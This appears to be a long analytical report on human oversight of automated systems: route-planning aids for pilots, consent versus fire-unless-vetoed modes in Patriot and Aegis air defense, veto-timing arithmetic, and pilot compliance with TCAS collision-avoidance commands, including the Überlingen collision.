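A ranked list that shows only one entry is a proposal. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested how proposals affect experienced people. Thirty airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, had to reroute flights around storms. Ten pilots sketched their own routes while the computer calculated time and fuel. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set for turbulence and rain. The last ten had all these tools, and the computer also proposed a route as soon as it detected a problem.

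The proposals were useful when the computer's route was good. In one case, passing north of a storm gave the aircraft a tailwind, while passing south gave it a headwind. All ten pilots who received a proposal went north, as did nine of the ten who could ask for one. Four of those who only sketched went south, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the pilots who only sketched never looked at the winds.

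In another case, the computer proposed an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms. It treated the weather forecast as certain, so it did not account for the risk that the storms would merge.

| | Sketching only | Route on request | Automatic proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots who explored more than one type of route in detail | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Pilots who chose the risky eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

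A difference between one and four pilots out of ten could easily be due to chance, but the pilots' reasoning is more informative. Several of those who received the proposal also looked at a western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end, and went back to the computer's route without examining it as critically. An operator working through a ranked list may likewise look for problems with the second and third options but never with the first.

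The computer's bad proposal also resulted from a default setting. The program looked for a route with no turbulence or rain, and the eastern route nominally met that condition. If a pilot allowed light turbulence and light rain, the program proposed the better western route. Pilots who automatically received a proposal saw only the default result until they changed the limits themselves.

Doing the work by hand didn't guarantee a good choice either. One pilot who sketched flew around the storms and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Another chose the risky eastern route without any suggestion, by deciding on one leg at a time. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, describe keeping a person "in the loop" as the typical "safety valve" for aids that fail in situations their designers didn't foresee. All thirty pilots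 in the earlier experiment were in the loop, and eight still chose the risky route.

Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer show the best route of each kind, such as one north of the storm and one south, so that the pilot would have to compare them. They warned that people might still fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one. An air-defense console could do the same for the three missiles, showing "one at each: 30% risk to the most valuable asset" beside "two at the most valuable: 9% risk, third asset undefended". If there was time, it could also show the option of holding one interceptor back.

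A crew may not have time to compare plans. AFCENT, the US Air Force's command for the Middle East, quotes a Patriot officer as saying that operators have "as little as 30 seconds" to decide whether to engage. But a commander can decide before a raid whether the battery should accept the certain loss of a minor asset to protect a major one. The computer could then use that decision to break ties and near-ties, so that the order of the list reflects the commander's preference.

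## Prompts that ask for consent and prompts that fire unless vetoed

A Patriot crew may have about 30 seconds to answer a proposed engagement. Sometimes nobody answers in time, perhaps because the operator is on the radio, looking at another track or still unsure. The system then fires the missile if it is set to management by exception, but not if it is set to management by consent.

### What silence does in Patriot and Aegis

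*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares Patriot's modes with those of Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air-defense system. Aegis offers much the same choice through "doctrines", sets of rules that the crew switches on. The Auto SM (Standard Missile) doctrine works by consent, like Patriot's semi-automatic mode. The computer notifies the crew of a threatening target, and the crew engages it by hand. Auto-Special works by exception, like Patriot's automatic mode, so the computer fires by itself unless a person stops it.

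Both systems also let the crew choose who identifies tracks, so silence can accept one of the computer's judgments without accepting the other:

| Identification | Engagement | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | By consent | Nobody identifies the track, and no missile leaves |
| Automatic | By consent | The computer's identification stands, but no missile leaves |
| Automatic | By exception | The computer's identification stands, and the missile leaves |

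In the middle arrangement, the operator accepts the label "hostile" by not objecting to it. Aegis also has a Drop-Track doctrine, which removes tracks from the display if they look like weather clutter or other false returns, and operators can't object to a removal they don't notice.

Crews can have their own defaults. A 1991 Navy training manual, which Kahn and colleagues quote, warns that IFF equipment may fail, but says crews must assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and no correct reply comes. So even if a ship's system requires consent before every shot, the crew could treat missing evidence as a reason to consent.

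Kahn and colleagues argue that the Navy relied more on human judgment and the Army more on automation. Several sailors share the work of identifying a track on an Aegis ship, and they can do it manually even when the system is in an autonomous mode. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. The Navy's approach did not prevent the Vincennes from shooting down an airliner.

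One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode was adapted from Safeguard, a very different 1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A mistaken shot there was unlikely to hit a friendly aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War because ballistic missiles left too little time for anything else. Hawley's main complaint is that the mode is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator can influence an engagement.

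### How long a veto takes

A veto is useful only if the operator can find a reason to use it in time. Suppose the computer is wrong, the console contains evidence of the error, and the time an operator needs to find that evidence follows a lognormal distribution, with most times near the middle and a few much longer. If the median is 12 seconds and the standard deviation of the natural logarithm is 0.5, about two-thirds of the times are between 7 and 20 seconds. These values are invented because nobody has published such times for air-defense crews.

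The share of justified vetoes that arrive within t seconds is

Φ(ln(t / 12) / 0.5)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For 10 seconds, this is Φ(−0.36), or 36%.

| Time available | Justified vetoes that arrive in time |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 4% |
| 10 seconds | 36% |
| 15 seconds | 67% |
| 20 seconds | 85% |
| 30 seconds | 97% |
| 60 seconds | 99.9% |

Accounts of the Tornado shootdown differ on whether the crew had ten seconds or a minute. On these assumptions, a crew with ten seconds would miss most justified vetoes, while a crew with a minute would make nearly all of them. The extra time may not have mattered for the Tornado, because the result of the crew's main check, IFF, matched the wrong label, and a longer window doesn't help an operator whose console shows no sign of the error.

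The result for short windows depends heavily on the assumed median. If the median were 20 seconds, only 8% of justified vetoes would arrive within 10 seconds, but 99% would still arrive within 60.

The table also assumes that the operator starts looking as soon as the countdown starts. If the operator is busy with another track and notices five seconds late, a 10-second window becomes a 5-second one, and the share of justified vetoes made in time falls from 36% to 4%. If the console instead announced 20 seconds before the countdown that a track would probably meet the criteria for automatic firing, the operator would have 30 seconds in all, enough for 97% of justified vetoes. This would work only for tracks that approach the criteria gradually, not for one whose classification suddenly changes from "aircraft" to "ballistic missile."

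A Patriot operator can also abort an interceptor in flight, according to Hawley. If the interceptor takes 10 seconds to reach the target, a 10-second veto window effectively lasts 20 seconds, and the share rises to 85%. Aborting uses up an interceptor but saves the friendly aircraft. To catch the mistake, the crew has to keep questioning the label after the launch, when they are probably watching to see whether the missile hits.

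### Which default is better when time runs out

The same delay also affects consent prompts, because an operator who waits to finish checking may approve a correct engagement too late. Suppose the computer recommends 1,000 engagements, and 900 are correct. The operator has 10 seconds for each, checks perfectly if there is time, and finishes 36% of the checks. The other 64% get the default, which is to hold fire under a consent prompt and to fire under a veto prompt.

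| | Attackers the battery fails to engage | Friendly aircraft it fires on |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | 576 | 0 |
| Exception | 0 | 64 |

If firing on a friendly aircraft is ten times as bad as failing to engage an attacker, the total harm is 576 under consent and 640 under exception, so consent is slightly better. In general, let q be the share of recommendations that are right, k the relative harm of a mistaken shot and u the share of checks that nobody finishes. The average harm per recommendation is q × u under consent and (1 − q) × u × k under exception. Exception is better when q is above k / (k + 1), or about 91% when k is 10. This is also the threshold for firing on the computer's recommendation alone, because the default decides only the cases that nobody has finished checking.

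The time allowed for each decision affects how much the choice of default matters, but not which default is better. With 60 seconds per decision, fewer than one recommendation in 1,000 goes unchecked, and asking for consent gives almost the same results as firing unless vetoed. With 10 seconds, a battery's safety depends largely on a default that someone may have set weeks earlier, when the mix of missiles and aircraft was different.

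### How consent becomes automatic

The comparison assumes that operators who have to give consent finish checking first. If an operator instead approved every engagement after four seconds unless something looked wrong, they would find only about 1% of the errors that the console could reveal, based on the assumed times. Consent given that quickly is a weaker safeguard than a 10-second veto window, since an operator who used the full window would find 36% of those errors.

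The layout of a consent prompt can make it easier to accept a recommendation than to refuse it. A console might display "Engage track 12?" with the "Engage" button already selected, so that one press of the enter key fires the missile. To refuse, the operator would have to move to another button and perhaps confirm the choice. This design still counts as management by consent, since the missile doesn't launch unless the operator acts. No public account describes Patriot or Aegis as working this way, but ordinary software often does.

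Defaults can strongly affect what people choose. In 2003, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. The share who chose to be donors was 42% when the default was not to donate, 82% when the default was to donate, and 79% when there was no default. In 2019, Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults and found a fairly large average effect, though effects varied widely and some defaults had no effect.

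These studies are weak evidence about weapons. People deciding on organ donation have no deadline, no training and no correct answer. They may also take the default as a hint about what the designer recommends, whereas an air-defense console already displays its recommendation. And a console can't reproduce the condition with no default, because even if it leaves both buttons unselected, the missile still arrives when the operator presses neither.

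Repetition can have the same effect as a preselected button. If a crew sees 200 correct prompts in training, its members press "Engage" 200 times and never practice refusing. Doctors face a partly similar problem with software that warns them about unsafe prescriptions. A 2006 review of studies by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of these warnings. Many of the warnings were irrelevant, so overriding them was often right, but a doctor who dismisses dozens a day has little reason to read the next one closely.

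Drills also reward speed. Hawley reports that before the 2003 war, the Army judged Patriot crews mainly by whether they carried out set procedures. A crew trained this way can treat consent as one more step in the procedure. Hawley concludes that a system operated by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, whatever its mode.

Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed an engagement on a wrongly identified track, but they don't specify which incidents. Hawley writes that Patriot was in automatic mode when it shot down the F/A-18, so the Tornado shootdown is more likely to be one of these incidents. That would support the British account that the Patriot crew fired, and it would mean that a consent prompt did not prevent the shootdown.

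The console's records could show how much a crew checks recommendations before approving them. If the crew usually approves within three seconds, but finding evidence of an error takes about twelve, the crew can't be checking much. Trainers could also include wrong recommendations in drills and count how many the crew refuses, which would at least give the crew some practice at refusing.

### Consenting to more than one intended

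Operators can also consent without understanding what they are approving. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots flew eight simulated descents in which they had to approve the automation's proposed responses to air traffic control instructions. Each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the instruction contained incompatible goals, and in others, the automation carried out a sensible instruction inappropriately.

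The pilots often missed the conflict and so let the automation go ahead, especially when they had little time. They did particularly badly when the automation mishandled the instruction, and were most likely to miss the problem when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter blame the system's poor feedback and the pilots' difficulty predicting its next action.

Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, explains why extra actions by the automation are so hard to catch. Pilots in highly automated cockpits tend to look at the instruments that will confirm what they expect. For example, when a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude limits already entered for the descent. A pilot who expects only the runway to change is likely to check only the runway and miss the deletion.

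People can also miss an error when they look in the right place. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly 25% of pilots who opened the page containing evidence of an error still missed it because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

Approving an air-defense prompt can set off actions that the prompt doesn't state. "Engage track 12" might send one interceptor or two, or use up the interceptors that the crew was saving for a more valuable target. Before the F/A-18 shootdown, the order to bring the launchers to ready served as consent and released an engagement that the director apparently didn't intend. A better prompt would state everything that approval will set off, such as "Fire two interceptors at track 12; one left".

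Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that poor detection among pilots was associated with high trust in air traffic control and, more surprisingly, with low trust in the automated systems, possibly because pilots who distrusted the automation knew less about how it behaved and what to look for. If this holds for air-defense crews, warning them that the computer makes mistakes may not help much unless they also know what those mistakes look like.

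### The trouble with stepping in early or late

An operator with a veto must decide how much evidence to wait for before using it. Dekker and Woods studied this decision in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999) with four air traffic controllers, a pilot and a flight dispatcher. The group worked under proposed rules that would let aircraft choose their own routes and have controllers step in only for exceptions. In the study, an aircraft lost its radio and stopped reporting its altitude as a rush of other traffic approached.

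One controller wanted to control all the incoming aircraft at once. The others objected that this would be "a mad scramble" and would space the aircraft twice as far apart as necessary. Another suggested controlling only the nearest aircraft, but nobody could be sure what the ones behind would do. A general warning would have helped little because nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going. The group never agreed, and eventually one controller asked whether they had to do anything.

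Dekker and Woods call this a double bind. Controllers who step in early have little evidence to justify it and have to restrict many aircraft, since it isn't clear which are at risk. If they wait, they know more but take over a worse situation with less time left. The participants had no deadline, so the dilemma did not come from time pressure alone. The study involved one small group discussing an imagined future, so it can show how the problem arises but not how often.

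They also distinguish between an anomaly, which is something going wrong in the process, and an exception, which is a judgment that others are handling it badly. This exposes a weakness of automatic firing modes. A Patriot console alerts the crew to an apparent missile, which is an anomaly, but it gives no alert when the computer has misjudged the track, which is the exception the crew needs to notice.

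According to Dekker and Woods, an alarm at a fixed threshold doesn't solve the problem because designers typically set it to sound either too early to mean much or too late to help. They propose that the machine continuously show how much difficulty it is having. An air-defense console could do this by showing how close each track is to the limits for automatic firing and which readings are moving it closer to them.

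They also doubt that experience would teach controllers when to step in. If a controller intervenes early and no collision happens, no one can tell whether there would have been one. In air defense, failing to intervene can hide the evidence instead. A crew that vetoes a shot will soon see a missile land or an aircraft fly home. If the crew lets a mistaken shot go ahead, the console may show a destroyed missile, as it reportedly did when White was killed.

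### Experiments with drones and missile planning

In 2002, Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper compared consent and exception. Twelve people supervised one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets. They worked with manual control, with automation that needed their approval, and with automation that went ahead unless they stopped it. The decision aid was always right for half the participants and right 95% of the time for the others. The researchers didn't tell participants which version they had.

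Consent clearly improved some aspects of performance compared with both alternatives. But its effects on workload, awareness and trust depended on the number of drones and the aid's accuracy, so it wasn't better in every respect. Only six people used the aid that made mistakes, which is too few to tell how often people would miss a wrong proposal. Four drones are also far fewer than the forty tracks an air-defense operator may face, so the experiment provides little evidence about the loads at which consent is most likely to fail.

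Time pressure also affects how much people use automation when they have to ask for it. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues analyzed data from 16 people, mostly students, who matched cruise missiles to missions by hand or asked a computer for a plan. Everyone had five minutes for each of two problems. In one, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to replan.

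The odds of participants calling on the computer were about twice as high in the problem with the late change (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). Overall performance didn't differ significantly, perhaps because the extra help made up for the lost time. The computer's plans always met the fixed requirements but were usually not the best possible. The participant with the highest score under time pressure accepted the computer's plan as good enough, then improved it by changing one pair of missiles.

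If participants in this experiment did nothing, the computer provided no plan. Several said afterwards that they should have used the automation when the orders changed but had felt too pressured to think of it. An automatic proposal would have helped them, though a wrong one could have harmed them. The experiment didn't test that risk because the computer never broke the fixed requirements.

### The case for automatic firing

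The strongest reason to let a battery fire without approval is a saturation attack, in which the enemy sends more missiles at once than a crew can handle. Hawley, who has warned for years about Patriot's automatic mode, accepts that such attacks require a high level of automation. Hawley also describes the opposite error to blind trust, in which operators supervise the computer so closely that it can't respond fast enough.

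Suppose 40 tracks labeled as missiles arrive within one minute, and 38 of them are missiles. With the times assumed earlier, a check takes 13.6 seconds on average, so one operator can finish about four in the minute. If the battery needs the operator's consent to fire, about 34 missiles get through without being fired at. An operator who skips the checks and takes three seconds to select and approve each track can still approve only 20 of the 40.

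Under exception, the battery can fire at every track the operator hasn't cleared, as long as it has enough interceptors. It will probably fire on both of the tracks that aren't missiles. Even if each of those mistakes is ten times as bad as letting a missile through, the total harm is equivalent to about 20 missiles getting through, compared with 34 under consent. Similarly, some airliners' autopilots can now fly TCAS commands because a pilot's delay uses up time that the maneuver needs.

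The argument depends on 38 of the 40 tracks being real. If consoles switched to automatic whenever many missiles appeared, Echo Battery's console would have switched when it showed fifteen at once, which was when the crew had most reason to doubt it. A launch report from a satellite or another kind of sensor would be a safer trigger than the number of missile symbols on the battery's own screen.

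### Automatic for some tracks, consent for others

A battery can apply different consent rules to different categories of threat. In 2003, Patriot batteries could already handle ballistic missiles automatically and other targets differently. Separate rules seem sensible because a missile leaves operators less time to decide than a slow aircraft does, but the computer's classification determines which rule applies. If it mistakes an aircraft for a ballistic missile, the system will fire on the aircraft unless an operator vetoes the engagement, instead of waiting for consent.

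Consent by zone relies less on the classifier. The battery might fire automatically only at tracks that are heading for a defended city, are outside every friendly air corridor and are moving faster than 1,000 meters a second. The radar measures position and speed more directly than it identifies objects. An aircraft returning to base would fail the speed test even if it were mislabeled. A ghost track with a missile's apparent speed would still pass that test, and slower missiles would need the crew's approval. Under Aegis's Auto-Special doctrine, the system fires only at threats that meet preset parameters, which could include limits like these.

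The battery could also require consent only when the evidence conflicts. Chinnis and colleagues tested a condition close to this, called screening, on 24 people. In their manual condition, the system fired on an aircraft only if the operator typed its number. In the override condition, it fired on every aircraft that the computer labeled hostile unless the operator reversed the label. Under screening, the override rule applied only to aircraft for which at least three of four cues agreed. The computer marked the rest "unknown", and the system fired on those only if the operator typed their numbers.

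The table shows how often people made the best available decision about aircraft whose four cues split evenly:

| | Manual | Override | Screening | Computer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New aircraft every 11 seconds | 74.6% | 71.7% | 72.2% | 50% |
| New aircraft every 4 seconds | 61.3% | 64.5% | 70.9% | 50% |

When aircraft arrived slowly, the differences between the three conditions involving people could easily be due to chance. When aircraft arrived quickly, screening clearly beat the manual condition (p = 0.005) and probably beat override (p = 0.074). Manual and override didn't differ significantly, so the results give no sign that the default alone mattered much. But both kinds of error carried the same penalty, and the scores don't show whether one default led to more mistaken shots.

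Screening may have worked because it reduced the number of decisions. About 35% of the aircraft had evenly split cues, so when a new aircraft appeared every 4 seconds, one of these appeared about every 11.6 seconds. That is nearly the pace of the easier condition, where people had to judge every aircraft.

But the comparison covers only the aircraft that screening brought to people's attention. For about one aircraft in five, three of the computer's cues conflicted with a fifth cue that only people could use. The fifth cue was more reliable in those cases, so the computer's label was wrong about 58% of the time. Screening displayed these labels without marking them as doubtful. A battery that asked for consent only when its computer marked a label as doubtful would have the same weakness. Judging how serious it is would require the participants' results for these aircraft.

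Mixed designs also make it harder for operators to remember what will happen if they do nothing. Olson describes a similar confusion before an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg in 1992. The crew tried to set a descent angle of 3.0 degrees, but the autopilot was in another mode and treated the entry as a descent of 3,300 feet a minute. In a battery with mixed rules, an operator might safely leave one track alone to gain time, then do the same with the next and cause a missile to fire. Operators could easily forget a mode indicator at the edge of the screen during a raid. The console could instead mark each track on the map with what will happen if nobody acts, such as "holds" or "fires in 12 seconds".

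## TCAS resolution advisories: commands the pilot is meant to obey

Air-defense crews have to judge whether each recommendation is right, but airline pilots must follow commands from the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) without stopping to judge them. TCAS detects aircraft on a collision course and issues commands to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. Each command is officially called a resolution advisory (RA), but it takes priority over an air traffic controller's instructions.

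EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), from the organization that coordinates air traffic across Europe, dates the basic method behind TCAS to 1956. The US Congress required TCAS after an airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, killing 82 people. At least 25,000 aircraft now carry TCAS II, the type that issues commands.

### From a transponder reply to a command

TCAS works independently of air traffic control. It interrogates nearby aircraft by radio about once a second, and their transponders reply. The delay before a reply arrives gives the other aircraft's distance, and the reply contains its altitude. By comparing successive replies, the computer works out how fast the two aircraft are closing and whether the other one is climbing or descending. It then estimates the time to their closest approach:

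time = distance / closing speed

TCAS times its warnings by how long two aircraft have before they meet, because a warning at a fixed distance would come too late for aircraft closing fast or needlessly early for those closing slowly. Two aircraft 6 nautical miles apart have 24 seconds if they are closing at 900 knots, and 72 seconds at 300 knots.

A US Army aircraft manual, *TM 1-1520-218-10*, gives RA warning times that rise from 15 seconds near the ground to 35 seconds above 20,000 feet. Two aircraft closing at 900 knots get a quarter of a nautical mile nearer every second. At high altitude, their pilots would therefore get a first alert, the traffic advisory, when they were 12 miles apart, about 48 seconds before closest approach, and the RA at 8.75 miles. At 6 miles apart, they should already be maneuvering.

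The traffic advisory is a status display. A voice calls "Traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft's symbol turns amber. Pilots look for the aircraft and get ready for a command, but they must not maneuver yet. Most traffic advisories never lead to a resolution advisory (RA), because TCAS issues one only if it predicts that the aircraft will also pass too close vertically.

If both aircraft have TCAS II, their resolution advisories (RAs) must send them in opposite vertical directions. The first computer to detect a threat chooses up or down and sends a message that restricts the other to the opposite choice. If both choose the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the lower transponder address keeps its choice and the other reverses. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) found that only one aircraft received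 an RA in 84% of encounters over the busiest part of Europe.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, expects pilots to start responding to an advisory within 5 seconds, with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity. A standard climb command calls for 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second, which takes about 3 seconds to reach at that acceleration. If a level aircraft starts to respond T seconds before the closest approach, it will have moved about 25T − 39 feet vertically by then.

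| Seconds left when pilots start to respond | One aircraft responds | Both respond, in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 710 feet | 1,420 feet |
| 24 | 560 feet | 1,120 feet |
| 15 | 340 feet | 670 feet |
| 10 | 210 feet | 420 feet |

In practice, TCAS would weaken the command once the aircraft had enough vertical distance between them. But by these figures, a pilot who stops to check and responds at 15 seconds instead of 30 loses more than half the spacing.

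### What the pilot sees and hears

Many aircraft show the RA on the vertical-speed scale. A red band covers the rates of climb and descent to avoid, and a green band marks the rate to fly. Others, including the Boeing 737-800, put a pitch cue on the artificial horizon, the instrument that shows whether the nose is up or down. A red or orange trapezoid covers the nose angles to avoid, and the pilot flies out of it, with no green area to aim for.

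Some RAs require no change in vertical speed. "Monitor vertical speed" comes with only a red band, and the pilot can fly at any vertical speed outside it, whereas "Climb, climb" and "Descend, descend" leave almost no choice. The red band alone resembles the constraint-based display in the helicopter experiment, which marked what was possible and left the choice to the pilot.

If the first command isn't working, TCAS can strengthen it ("Increase climb") or reverse it ("Descend, descend NOW"). The word "NOW" and an urgent tone signal the reversal. But the current version of TCAS II, 7.1, sometimes reverses a command with "Maintain vertical speed, maintain", without "NOW". According to EUROCONTROL, a pilot who is partway through changing from a climb to a descent may then look at the vertical speed scale and find the current speed already in the red. TCAS announces "Clear of conflict" when the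 encounter ends.

Pilots also have a traffic display, but it is a poor basis for overruling the command. Its bearing error is typically about 5 degrees but can exceed 30, and a 10-degree error at 6 miles puts the other aircraft's symbol about a mile to one side. Most displays also omit the other aircraft's speed and past track, and none can show what air traffic control has told its pilot to do. The students in Skitka's study followed an aid over gauges they knew were always right, whereas a pilot who overrules TCAS because of the traffic display is trusting the less accurate source.

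### From "Adjust vertical speed" to "Level off"

In version 7.0, the pilot of an aircraft climbing or descending too fast toward another could hear the command "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". The pilot was then meant to reduce the rate to 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 feet a minute. The spoken command didn't specify whether to increase or reduce the rate, so the pilot had to check the display.

Some pilots did the opposite of what this command required and increased their vertical speed. EUROCONTROL's guide cites 15 such cases in French airspace in 2004 and 2005. Drozdowski, in a EUROCONTROL bulletin, reports as many as 23 incorrect responses a year in Europe. Even a correct response could trigger an RA in another aircraft. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing for pilots, describes an aircraft that follows the green band by climbing more slowly, but still passes the altitude its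 controller had assigned and triggers an RA in the aircraft above.

Version 7.1 replaced the command with "Level off, level off", which always means a vertical speed of zero. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, says the change was meant to make the required maneuver clearer. The new command is sometimes stronger than necessary, but pilots already know how to level off.

This is good practical evidence that the format of a command changes behavior, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the wording, because designers also changed the maneuver and nobody randomly assigned pilots to the old or new version. The error reports also omit the total number of "Adjust" commands pilots received.

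Later data suggest that the new command works better. Among 759 "Level off" commands in Michalski and Drozdowski's data, only one pilot changed vertical speed the wrong way by more than 300 feet a minute within 8 seconds. The method behind that count allows for reaction time and is much more lenient than the one used for the study's best-known figures.

### Two commands at once

On January 31, 2001, a Boeing 747 and a DC-10 carrying 677 people between them nearly collided near Yaizu, Japan. TCAS told the Boeing's crew to climb and the DC-10's crew to descend. At about the same time, a controller told the Boeing to descend, and its crew obeyed the controller, so both aircraft were descending. After seeing each other, the crews avoided a collision with violent last-moment maneuvers that injured 100 people on the Boeing.

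Seventeen months later, on July 1, 2002, nearly the same conflict led to a collision between a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet near Überlingen, killing all 71 people aboard. Both aircraft had been flying at 36,000 feet. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigators (BFU), covers the collision. The timeline combines the BFU's records with an account of the Tupolev's last minute by Learmount, a journalist at the magazine FlightGlobal.

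| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | The controller tells the crew to descend quickly | |
| 36 | TCAS commands a climb | TCAS commands a descent |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction | |
| 13 | | The crew tells the controller it is making a "TCAS descent" |
| 8 | TCAS commands a faster climb | |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

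The Tupolev's pilots had started descending before TCAS commanded a climb. The BFU's transcript includes the remark "It says 'climb'", the reply that the controller was guiding them down, and then the question "Descend?" The controller's second call may have led them to keep descending. The controller didn't know that TCAS had issued commands on either aircraft.

The Tupolev's crew received conflicting commands from the controller and TCAS, and they obeyed the controller rather than acting on their own judgment. The collision happened because they followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. Either command could have worked if both crews had followed the same source. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, it would have passed about 1,110 feet above the Tupolev, which had descended that far by the time of the collision. If both crews had followed TCAS, one plane would have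 climbed and the other descended.

TCAS might have corrected the mistake by telling the Boeing to climb, but version 7.0 would not reverse a command while the two aircraft were within 100 feet of each other vertically, as they were while descending together. EUROCONTROL's 2012 briefing identifies this flaw as a contributory factor in both accidents. But the aircraft in Japan carried the older version 6.04a, and only version 7.0 introduced reversals between two equipped aircraft. Version 7.1 can reverse a command in this situation if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first RA and at least 4 remain. At Überlingen, that would have left about 22 seconds for a reversal.

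FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports the BFU's findings about the people involved. The BFU also found that the international and national instructions for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, according to Aviation Safety Network, an accident database. The company that ran air traffic control had also tolerated for years the practice of one of its two night controllers leaving to rest.

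FlightGlobal quotes the BFU as concluding that TCAS allows "only one procedure" after an RA, which is to follow the command. A crew that checks with the controller first may run out of time to avoid the other aircraft.

The rules now explicitly require pilots to follow an RA even when a controller contradicts it, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Pilots must never maneuver against an RA. Stall, wind shear and ground proximity warnings take precedence over it. A pilot who gets a conflicting instruction from a controller replies "Unable, TCAS RA". Once a crew reports that it is responding to an RA, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

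Obeying a resolution advisory (RA) matters more than following most advice because the other aircraft's RA depends on it. EUROCONTROL warns that a pilot who ignores an RA can leave the other aircraft less protected than if the pilot's own aircraft had no TCAS. The other aircraft's TCAS is limited to commands in one direction, on the assumption that the first aircraft will go the other way.

### How often pilots comply

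Even with this rule, pilots often respond late or weakly. Michalski and Drozdowski examined 1,176 first RAs that lasted at least 8 seconds, drawn from 12 months of radar data. They used a strict method, checking whether the aircraft had reached the required vertical speed, and a more lenient one, checking whether it was doing as well as it could after a 5-second reaction and normal acceleration.

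| Response after 8 seconds | Strict method | Method allowing for reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Followed correctly | 38% | 55% |
| Right direction, but too weak | 24%, including no response | 31% |
| No response | Counted in other rows | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The columns cover slightly different sets of RAs. Neither includes the "Monitor vertical speed" commands, because the radar data didn't contain the limits pilots had to respect.

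The 34% figure is mostly an artifact of the strict method. If an aircraft is climbing at 2,100 feet a minute when TCAS commands "Level off", a pilot who reacts in 5 seconds and then slows the climb as expected will still be climbing at about 650 feet a minute 8 seconds after the command. The strict method can count that as flying the opposite way. The report's first edition, in 2020, had only the strict figures. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, an appeal to pilots and controllers from their international federations, repeated the 34% without this explanation.

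The lenient method still shows poor compliance with the most demanding commands. Pilots correctly followed 63% of "Level off" commands but only 31% of commands to climb or descend. Compliance was lowest among pilots in level flight. Of the 38 told to climb or descend, 2 did so correctly and 24 showed no measurable response after 8 seconds. Some of those pilots may have been about to respond, since radar software takes time to register a change in vertical speed.

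Earlier estimates vary, partly because researchers defined compliance differently:

- EUROCONTROL found 60% compliance with climb and descend commands in an earlier study of airspace around busy airports, and linked five very close encounters to pilots who hadn't complied.
- Fortune (2015) describes another EUROCONTROL study, based on more than 800 flights, in which about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct action. The share rose to 36% for follow-up commands.
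- Researchers using US radar data estimated compliance at 41% for climb commands and 59% for descend commands. US guidance lets crews decline a command if they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can stay clear, so some of these refusals may have been legitimate.

These numbers show that pilots don't always respond promptly and fully, even with a spoken command, a colored display and a duty to obey. The numbers can't establish whether compliance has improved or worsened.

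Compliance appears to matter for safety. Michalski and Drozdowski used the lenient method to examine the closest encounters with a single climb or descend command. The 7 aircraft whose pilots followed the command averaged about 460 feet of vertical spacing from the other aircraft, compared with about 280 feet for the 26 that showed no response. The groups are small, and the encounters may have differed in other ways.

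TCAS gives crews no commands when it is set to show traffic advisories only, a mode meant for situations such as an engine failure. In two weeks of airline data, 696 of 122,068 flights (0.6%) spent at least 5 minutes in this mode at higher altitudes. Michalski and Drozdowski believe most of these crews had selected the wrong setting. The mistake is easy to miss because the traffic display still shows the surrounding aircraft.

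### Why pilots deviate

Michalski and Drozdowski didn't study pilots' reasons, but EUROCONTROL's guide lists three main causes of inappropriate responses: pilots misread the display or mishear the voice, put a controller's instruction first, or make their own maneuver after seeing the other aircraft. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes FAA guidance that also lists fear of being investigated for leaving an assigned altitude. According to this guidance, a crew that doesn't respond takes on responsibility for staying clear of the other aircraft.

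The compliance data are consistent with pilots being reluctant to leave an assigned altitude. A pilot in level flight usually has to leave that altitude to obey "Climb", whereas obeying "Level off" often means leveling off a little earlier than the controller's clearance already called for. But climb and descend commands also require a larger maneuver, which may explain part of the gap in compliance.

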